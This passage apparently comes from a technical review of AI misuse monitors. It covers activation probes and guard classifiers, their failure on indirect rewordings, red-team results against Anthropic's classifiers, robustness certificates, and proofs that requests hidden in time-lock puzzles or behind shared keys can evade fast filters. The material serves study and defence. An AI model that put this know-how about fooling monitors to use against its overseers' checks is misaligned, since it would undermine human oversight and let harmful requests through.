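The second test of a smooth monitor uses pairs of requests that share a topic and style but differ in purpose. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built several sets of these pairs, matching each disguised harmful request with a harmless one. When three models answered 70 of the pairs, they gave harmful help for 26% to 61% of the harmful requests but for at most 1.4% of the harmless ones.

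The widely repeated AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69, which is not far above chance, comes from an early version of the study that used 163 pairs and three models. The current version reports 0.70 to 0.86 for 70 pairs and five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. That is still a large drop from the 0.996 or higher that the same probes scored on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests.

The probes did detect most of the differences in purpose, scoring the harmful request in a pair higher between 83% and 93% of the time. The AUROC is lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless question about a dangerous topic can outscore a harmful one about a milder topic. Similarly, in Frias's comparison of sentence embeddings, a change of meaning had a detectable but smaller effect than other differences between the texts.

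This makes it hard to choose a single threshold. With thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests in the original data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, the same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts. A monitor can therefore pass a standard test for false alarms and still flag most innocent questions about sensitive subjects. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the probes misclassified 23% to 33% of the requests.

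Classifiers trained directly on matched pairs worked much better with the same activations. They reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995 on pairs not used in training and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets. Some of this success may come from wording, because text-only classifiers with similar training scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the 70 pairs. Adding activations to these text-only classifiers did not measurably improve them.

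Whitening reached 0.95 to 0.97 without training on the pairs. It rescales the activations so that directions in which requests vary widely count for less. Suppose the average harmful and harmless training requests differ by 10 units in topic and 2 in purpose. An ordinary probe based on the difference in averages gives topic five times as much weight. If the standard deviation is 10 units for topic and 0.5 for purpose, rescaling both to 1 turns the differences into 1 and 4, so purpose gets four times as much weight. Schwarz computed the whitened direction from a broader, manually reviewed collection of 4,082 requests, so better training data may also have helped.

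Whitening changes how distance is measured, so two requests that look alike under the old measure may be well separated under the new one. So the failure of the ordinary probes on these models did not mean that the activations lacked the necessary information. Setting a threshold was still difficult. With thresholds from the broader collection, whitening and a related method caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs but also flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones.

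### Retraining a guard to ignore explicitness

Karne used the three-level rewrites to retrain Qwen3Guard, with 450 of the harmful requests in the training data and the other 197 held out for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests when they were worded indirectly, and the second column below gives the share of these that the guard caught. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

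| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | False alarms on indirect harmless prompts | False alarms on XSTest | Average recall on 24 other harmful test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
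| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The 98% and 89% recall figures come from different training recipes. The first used ordinary harmless prompts alongside the harmful rewrites, so indirect wording was far more common among the harmful examples. The guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly. In the second recipe, the harmless prompts were also written at all three levels. This reduced those false alarms to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%.

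After retraining with either recipe, the guards flagged more harmless prompts that contain alarming words, about one in ten on XSTest, up from one in 250. Training on harmful requests in their original wording had the same effect, so the rewrites were not the cause. Words such as "kill" appeared in the harmful training examples but rarely in the harmless ones.

A common remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. When Karne added 1,350 of these from OR-Bench to the training on original wordings, the guard's recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. The added prompts were mostly indirect questions about sensitive topics, all labeled "safe", so the guard learned to classify that style as safe. When Karne added them to the balanced recipe, recall on the test requests stayed high, but the improvement on the 24 other test sets disappeared.

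The last recipe was more careful. It included harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels of explicitness. It also penalised the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless text, using

loss = −log p(correct label) + Σₖ sₖ (log sₖ − log tₖ)

for harmless examples, where sₖ and tₖ are the probabilities that the retrained and original guards give to verdict k. The second term is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. This roughly halved the false alarms on XSTest, to 4.8%, at the cost of slightly lower recall on the other test sets.

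Retraining had the same effect on Llama Guard 3, but with more false alarms. Training on the harmful rewrites alone raised its recall from 5% to 99% and its false alarm rate on indirect harmless prompts to 38%. With the balanced recipe, recall was 91% and that false alarm rate fell to 1.3%, but the model still flagged 30% of XSTest. Karne did not retrain any activation monitors, so we don't know whether they would improve as much.

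The results of all these recipes fit the rule that a guard learns to use a style of wording as a shortcut if that style appears mostly under one label. Once developers notice a shortcut, they can remove it by including the style under both labels.

### Monitors for real products

Anthropic's classifiers had to handle both determined attackers and ordinary customers. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for the model's answers. Anthropic used written rules about permitted and forbidden content to guide the generation of synthetic training data, and large collections of harmless text to help limit false alarms.

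Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, which judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. They had people try to get past several versions to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

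| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The improvement from judging the whole exchange could be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

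The two-stage version saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only triggers another check.

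The final system uses a linear probe in its first stage and a probe combined with a separate classifier in its second. On Anthropic's real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the company's first system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert attackers outside the main programme found such attacks on the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

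Attacks that get past the classifiers may also make the answers worse. Two attacks on the first system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49.0% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find other attacks that weaken the model less.

Google's probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini use only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens can lose a short harmful passage in a long document. Suppose 20 tokens score 5 and the other 1,980 score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless, but the highest score is still 5. One of their new designs therefore adds up the highest scores,

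f = the sum over h of the maximum over j of (v_h · y_j)

where y_j is the processed activation at token j and each v_h is a learned vector that looks for a different pattern. This handled long prompts better.

Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system did slightly better than either, although the error bars were wide. It used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

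Schwarz cites false-positive rates for the Gemini probe of 0.7% on general traffic and 6.71% on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The second rate is nearly ten times the first, even though the probe was trained partly on harmless prompts of this kind. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can succeed more often than any of these rewording tests suggest. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

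### Why the deployed systems look better

Anthropic's system checks the answer as well as the request. An indirect question can lead to an explicit answer, so the monitor may detect harm in the answer that it missed in the request. All the monitors in Karne's comparison checked only the request. Access to the answer can't explain Google's results, though, because the Gemini probes don't check the answer either.

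Training data probably explains another part of the difference. Karne trained activation probes on 3,000 general examples, while Anthropic and Google each prepared data for one area of misuse. When Karne retrained one guard on a few hundred rewritten requests, its recall rose from 24% to 89%. Training data may also explain why most of Karne's combinations of monitors did not help, while Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together. Karne's monitors could rely on the same shortcuts because they were trained on similar general data.

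The studies also count different things as failures. Karne counted every harmful request that got through. Anthropic's main measure counts attacks that work on most of eight questions, because a reliable method is more useful to an attacker than one that works once. A system could therefore let through a fair number of individual requests and still have no high-risk vulnerability by Anthropic's measure.

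False-alarm rates are also hard to compare. Most of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so 0.05% of all exchanges could be a large share of the relevant ones. If one exchange in 1,000 involved legitimate work on dangerous pathogens, a system that flagged half of those and nothing else would have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which suggests that false alarms in that field were a real problem.

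Finally, the two sets of tests barely overlap in subject. The study left out 29 requests, most of them about biology, that Karne had collected but Claude refused to rewrite. Biological weapons are among the subjects Anthropic trained its classifiers to recognise.

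## What can be proved if harmfulness is assumed to be smooth?

If harmfulness is smooth, a monitor can in principle learn it from examples, but it may need far more examples than anyone could collect. Smoothness also lets researchers certify that a monitor's verdict stays the same near a given input, though not that the verdict is correct. Two recent theorems prove that certain defences can't work perfectly, but both rely on narrow assumptions that most of the monitors described so far don't fully meet.

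### How many examples does a monitor need?

Suppose each request is a point in a unit cube with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the harm score has Lipschitz constant L. A developer wants to know every score to within δ. One method is to divide the cube into cells of width δ/L, grade one request in each cell, and use its score for the whole cell. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, two points in the same cell are at most δ/L apart, so their scores differ by at most δ. The number of cells is

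(L/δ)^d

With L = 10 and δ = 0.1, there are 10^4 cells in two dimensions and 10^20 in ten. Grading 10^20 requests at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

Choosing the requests more cleverly would not help much. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) describes the standard proof, which constructs a "fooling function" that is zero at every sampled point but large almost everywhere else. To apply the idea here, suppose every graded request scored 0.5. At a distance s from the nearest one, the true score could be 0.5 + Ls or 0.5 − Ls, and the grades would be consistent with either. To keep the error within δ, the developer needs a graded request within δ/L of every point. That takes at least (L/2δ)^d requests, which is still about 10^17 in the ten-dimensional example.

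The difficulty also arises for functions without sharp corners. *Approximation of Functions* gives similar results for functions that have derivatives of every order. Using a bigger neural network doesn't avoid it either. By a theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the network size needed to approximate every function with L = 1 grows exponentially with the dimension.

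*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains why using a function that has a separate bump in each of the cube's 2^d corners. Each bump can point up or down, and seeing one gives no information about the others, so a learner needs samples from most of the corners.

Yet the probes described earlier learned from a few thousand examples, using activations with thousands of dimensions. This was possible because they rely on a much stronger assumption than smoothness. A linear probe assumes that harmfulness depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, so with 4,096 dimensions it has only 4,096 weights and a constant to learn. The exponential bounds apply to methods that must work for every function with a given L. A linear probe's success on new requests suggests that the labels follow a much simpler pattern than smoothness requires.

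The Lipschitz constant L can also be misleading because a single pair of points can make it arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points this out and replaces the worst-case constant with an average one. This could suit harmfulness well if it changes gradually in most places and sharply in only a few, such as between "withhold" and "administer". But an attacker can target the places where it changes sharply, so a small average error may not be very reassuring.

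### Labels that rarely change between neighbours

Many monitors learn from yes-or-no labels, for which a Lipschitz condition is too restrictive to be useful. If the labels satisfied the condition with constant L, any two points with different labels would have to be at least 1/L apart (Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011, *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*). In a connected space, where one can move gradually from any point to any other, every point would then need the same label.

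They propose a weaker condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness, which allows neighbours to have different labels as long as this is rare. For a random request x and every distance r,

Pr(some y within r of x has a different label) ≤ φ(r)

where φ is a function that rises with r. The more slowly it rises from zero, the fewer requests lie close to a change of label.

For example, suppose requests lie on a line from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 are harmful. If the requests are spread evenly, 10% of them are within 0.05 of the boundary. If their density is instead proportional to the distance from 0.5, so that they are rarer near the boundary, only 1% are that close. The label changes equally abruptly in both cases, but the second has a tenth as many requests near the change.

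*Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) estimates this kind of smoothness from data by finding each point's nearest neighbours and calculating the share with a different label. For harmfulness, the result would depend heavily on which requests the researchers included. Harmfulness would look much smoother in a collection of obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests than in Schwarz's matched pairs, which share a topic and style but differ in purpose.

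Urner and colleagues also worked out how many labelled examples a learner needs if it gives each new point the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. If points with different labels are always at least r apart, the number grows in proportion to

(√d/r)^d

This is because a cell of width r/√d is too small to contain points with different labels, so one labelled example determines the label of the whole cell. With r = 0.1, there are 200 such cells in two dimensions and 10^15 in ten dimensions. The weaker condition, with a suitable φ, also gives a bound that grows exponentially with the dimension.

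Real requests may occupy only a tiny fraction of these cells, however. If they fall in just k cells, then after m random examples the expected share of requests in cells without an example is at most

k / (2.718 · m)

With 1,000 occupied cells and 10,000 examples, the chance that an ordinary request falls in an unlabelled cell is 3.7%, whatever the dimension. Concentrated data can therefore make learning practical even in a space with thousands of dimensions. But an attacker who can try many requests may find the unlabelled cells on purpose.

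### Keeping the classes apart

A stronger assumption is that harmful and harmless requests never come close to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call two classes r-separated if every point in one is at least 2r from every point in the other. They proved that some classifier then labels every point correctly and keeps the same label when the point moves by less than r. For harmful and harmless requests, it would use the score

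f(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless request − distance to the nearest harmful request) / 2r

and call x harmful if f(x) is positive. A harmful request scores at least 1 because the nearest harmless one is at least 2r away. Likewise, a harmless request scores at most −1. The Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r, so moving by less than r changes the score by less than 1 and can't change its sign.

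Yang and colleagues measured the gaps in four collections of images. In CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, the two most similar training images with different labels differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who test classifiers on these images usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. The gaps in the other collections were also well above the changes usually tested, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. Classifiers that are accurate and robust to such changes therefore exist for these images.

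The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to train one. The formula for f requires knowing where all the harmful and harmless points are, including those nobody has labelled yet. The most robust training methods Yang and colleagues tested produced classifiers that did much worse on new images than on their training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much robust classification depends on the amount of training data.

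Any finite set of distinct points has a smallest gap, so text probably satisfies the separation assumption too, but with gaps too small to be useful. In the sentence embeddings Frias tested, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" were 0.28 apart, so r can be at most 0.14. The guarantee would then cover only texts with a cosine similarity above about 0.99 to a known example. Many faithful paraphrases would fall outside that range, because in Frias's tests differences in wording affected distance more than reversals of meaning did.

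These gaps concern harm labels on texts. There may be no gap for actual danger, because a defender and an attacker can send identical requests.

### Certifying that a verdict won't change

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the same verdict for every input within some distance of a given one. The simplest kind uses the classifier's own Lipschitz constant. If a score is m above the alarm threshold and the constant is L, the score stays above the threshold for any move shorter than

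m/L

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether to approve changes to a model's weights. The check approves a change only if the new weights are within m/L of weights already known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, it approved 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, the guarantee at that scale depended on estimated Lipschitz constants, and an estimate from samples can be too low, which would make the certified distance too large.

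The Lipschitz bounds known for transformers are usually far too large for this method. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by building a smoother classifier out of an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Report the majority verdict.

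Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict. For a yes-or-no classifier, the majority verdict can't change for any move shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. This works because moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by a large amount. With σ = 0.1, R is 0.128 if p is 0.9 and 0.309 if p is 0.999. In practice p has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

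The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 6.4, which is 50 times the certified distance of 0.128. The original classifier has to give consistent answers under this noise, and usually needs retraining to do so. You also can't add a small amount of noise to a word, so for text the noise has to go into embeddings or activations. The certificate then covers nearby vectors, many of which don't correspond to any text.

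Smoothing makes the classifier smooth whether or not harmfulness is. Suppose a smoothed guard uses Frias's embeddings and labels "withhold the study drug" safe with p = 0.999 and σ = 0.1. The certificate covers every embedding within a distance of 0.309, and "administer the study drug" is 0.28 away. The guard is therefore guaranteed to label it safe too, which is wrong if administering the drug would be dangerous.

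### Certifying the last layer of a guard

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify a whole region of harmful text instead of the neighbourhood of one input. They trained three guards, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text. Each guard converts a text into a vector x and then computes the same kind of score as a simple probe, σ(w · x + b). Here σ is now the function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They checked only the step that computes the score from x.

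To define the region, they ran 10,000 toxic texts through each guard and drew a box around the resulting vectors, after rotating the axes to make it fit more tightly. If coordinate i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value of w · x + b anywhere inside is

z_min = b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If the score at this worst corner is above the threshold, every vector in the box is flagged. With w = (2, −1), b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, suppose the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. Then z_min is 1, the score is 0.73, and the box passes. If the second coordinate runs from 0 to 3 instead, z_min is −1, the score is 0.27, and the box fails. The calculation is exact and fast, even with thousands of coordinates.

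No guard passed, with either one box or several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. A failure can be a false alarm, because the worst corner of a box may be a vector that no text produces. But some of the toxic texts inside the boxes did get very low scores, between 0.002 and 0.070. A box that contains even one missed text always fails, so an ordinary test of the same texts would also have exposed these errors.

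Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with clouds described by normal distributions and calculated how much of each cloud the guard would flag:

| Guard | Share of the cloud flagged, usual threshold | Share flagged, more cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

The two thresholds were identical for Llama. BERT's perfect result came from lowering its threshold from 0.48 to 0.13. In a test on 200 texts, that change raised its false alarms from 6 to 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

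These percentages describe the fitted clouds, which may not match the texts well. The Llama guard caught all 100 toxic texts in that test but only 80% of its cloud. Llama's vectors have so many dimensions that Kezins and colleagues had to use a simpler cloud that ignores correlations between coordinates.

Even if a guard passed, some harmful texts might produce vectors outside the certified region. In one check, the researchers built Llama's box from 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others from the same collection. Only 23% of the new texts fell inside. A certificate for that box would have given no assurance about the other 77%, or about requests for weapons or fraud, which the collection wasn't meant to cover. The simpler cloud captured up to 97% of new toxic texts, but it can provide only a probability.

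A certificate for the last layer also doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording, because the rest of the transformer can turn a small change of wording into a large change in that layer's vector. For example, softer wording moved Karne's indirect requests a long way along Gemma's harmfulness direction without changing what they asked for.

### The Defense Trilemma

Certificates are attempts to prove that a safeguard works. Bhatt and colleagues used smoothness to prove that one kind of safeguard can't work perfectly. It is a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let f(x) be the harm score of the model's answer to prompt x, let τ be the threshold for an unsafe answer, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. They would like D to have three properties:

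- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It makes every answer safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

Bhatt and colleagues proved that no wrapper can have all three properties if f is continuous and the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

Because the space is connected, there is a point z on the edge of the safe region with f(z) = τ, and safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper D leaves those safe prompts unchanged. Since D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too, so D(z) = z. The answer to z therefore still scores exactly τ, which is not below the threshold.

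If f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K, the wrapper also has limited power near z. A prompt x ends up at most K · dist(x, z) from z, because D keeps z where it is. The harm score can change by at most L times that distance, so

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK · dist(x, z)

For example, with L = 5 and K = 2, a prompt 0.01 away from z can't be more than 0.1 below the threshold.

This bound quickly becomes useless if f is steep. Bhatt and colleagues measured a slope of 23.63 for GPT-3.5-turbo. With that slope, K = 1, τ = 0.5 and a prompt one grid cell (0.04) from z, the bound is −0.45. Scores can't be negative, so the bound rules nothing out.

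### What slips through?

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, as an example shows. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A wrapper leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and replaces it with 1 − x from 0.5 upwards, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and a score of 0.51 becomes 0.49. This wrapper is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone. The only prompt it fails to make safe is x = 0.5, whose score is exactly at the threshold.

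If a score of 0.5 is only mildly undesirable, this failure hardly matters. The developer could also set the threshold a little below the level that causes real concern. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend choosing τ so that answers at the threshold are benign.

The result changes if harmfulness jumps. Suppose f is 0 on one side of 0.5 and 1 on the other. Everything then depends on the score at 0.5 itself:

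- If f(0.5) = 1, the safe prompts are those strictly below 0.5. A continuous wrapper that leaves them unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so a fully harmful prompt gets through.
- If f(0.5) = 0, the safe prompts include 0.5. The wrapper that replaces x with 1 − x above 0.5 now makes every prompt safe, and it has all three properties.

Without smoothness, the outcome can be worse than the theorem predicts or it can be fine, depending on the score of a single point. No experiment on real prompts could show which outcome applies.

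Bhatt and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. It applies where f rises steeply but the wrapper moves prompts in directions that barely lower their scores. Let ℓ be the largest drop or rise in f that the wrapper causes per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. Any prompt stays unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z)

In the example with f(x) = x, both ℓ and K are 1, so f would have to rise by more than 2 per unit of distance. It rises by only 1, so no such region exists.

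To test this on their GPT-3.5-turbo map, they designed a wrapper that moved points almost at right angles (89.5°) to the direction in which harm falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did. With another wrapper, which could move each point up to eight cells towards safety, none of the map's 66 unsafe cells stayed unsafe. The theorem doesn't apply to that wrapper because it wasn't continuous. Both wrappers only moved points on the map, without rewriting any text.

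### Defences the theorem does not cover

A wrapper can easily be discontinuous, and most deployed monitors are. In the one-dimensional example, a wrapper could leave x unchanged below 0.5 and replace any x of 0.5 or more with 0. This preserves safe prompts and makes every answer safe, but the wrapper's output jumps at 0.5. A guard model that blocks a request and returns a refusal does much the same thing. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not apply to classifiers that reject requests, filters on the model's answers, or human review. The theorems also don't apply to safety training, because training changes f.

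Real prompts are also separate strings of text, so there may be no prompt exactly on the threshold. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead proved that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. An unsafe prompt u becomes a safe prompt D(u), and D(u) stays unchanged, so both end up as D(u). This is a minor drawback. A wrapper could replace every harmful request with "Explain that you can't help" and still work as intended, although the developer would need to save the original request first in order to investigate attacks.

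The theorem holds for every wrapper, even one with access to the true value of f for each prompt. In practice, monitors fail mainly because their estimates of f are wrong. Gemma answered many indirect requests that all of Karne's monitors missed, and those failures were not caused by a point exactly on a boundary.

### Requests that no fast filter can detect

Rejecting requests avoids the Defense Trilemma, but a filter still has to tell which requests to reject. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of malicious prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter would flag both kinds at almost the same rate, so to block 99% of the malicious prompts, it would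 have to block about 99% of the innocent ones too.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In a well-known type, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and using more computers is thought not to speed this up.

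Suppose r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Solving the puzzle directly takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and find the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2^4, or 16. With large primes and t equal to a trillion, the shortcut is still quick, but the direct route takes a trillion squarings. In the proof, the malicious prompt hides a request behind a puzzle of this kind that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't.

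The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. This is unproven but widely accepted in cryptography.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. If it were equally powerful, it could solve the puzzle too.
- The filter can't use the model's weights or internal workings once it is deployed. During training, it can send the model prompts and observe the answers.
- The model finds and solves the hidden puzzles, and then carries out the requests inside them.

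The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues describe their model's behaviour as contrived and don't claim that ordinary chatbots work this way. They proved only that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter. They argue that contrived weaknesses still deserve attention, because attackers have exploited theoretical flaws before. In 2016, for example, someone used one to steal more than $60 million from programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

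They also proved versions that allow a far more powerful filter, as long as its running time doesn't grow exponentially. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and in another it has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden requests. These versions could matter if someone tampered with a model before a company deployed it. Letting the filter edit prompts instead of just blocking them doesn't necessarily solve the problem, if the hidden message can survive the edits.

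A filter on the model's answers might catch harm that a prompt filter misses, because a hidden request can still produce harmful instructions in plain English. But Ball and colleagues prove that answer filters can fail too. They again assume that time-lock puzzles exist, and construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful answers from another model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. A puzzle inside the answer hides the harmful content. They also give a more ordinary example of harm that is hard to detect, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. Even a careful human reviewer might miss the harm in such a plan, or in software with a well-hidden flaw.

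The theorem about prompts doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's activations while it runs. If the model solves a puzzle and acts on the request hidden in it, its activations must carry some information about that request. But a probe trained only on ordinary requests might not recognise it.

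## Can rare harmful outputs be forecast from common ones?

Researchers can often measure the risk of a few hundred prompts and forecast roughly how risky the worst of many thousands will be. The risk from one prompt can change erratically with its wording, but the distribution of risk across many prompts often follows a regular curve, which can be extended to prompts too rare to appear in a test. The forecast fails if future prompts differ from the tested ones, or if the test misses the most dangerous kind.

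### The risk behind a refusal

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as

p(x) = the probability that a randomly sampled answer to prompt x shows a given behaviour

A model can refuse two prompts even if the probability of a harmful answer is one in a hundred for the first and one in a billion for the second. A test that samples one answer to each will probably miss this difference, but the difference matters once millions of people use the model.

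Many refused requests still have a nonzero probability, p, of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

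Paraphrasing a request could change p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12 with the original wording and 0.0015 with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. One prompt's p is clearly a poor predictor of another's, even though the highest of 25 estimates will tend to look extreme and estimates as small as 5 × 10^−12 are very uncertain.

### Extending the curve

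Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among n future prompts from a much smaller sample of m prompts:

1. Measure p for each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
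5. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of curves. For the Gumbel family, log S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this family. Under this assumption, −log p follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by the same factor.

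Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts and finds that 1 in 100 has a p of at least 10^−8 and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the line implies that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Number of prompts | Highest p to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | Forecast |
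| 100,000 | 10^−1 | Forecast |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly see nothing harmful. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer one time in ten. The forecast also depends heavily on the few highest measurements. If the second measurement had been 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast would have been about 1% instead of 10%.

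### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they had a model write 100,000 prompts and measured the probability that each prompt would produce one specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and earlier versions of both without chat training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

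Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The line through the top ten scores was still better than a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

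The probability of one specific answer can be far below the total probability of all harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But these probabilities were much larger than those of specific answers, which left less room for very large errors.

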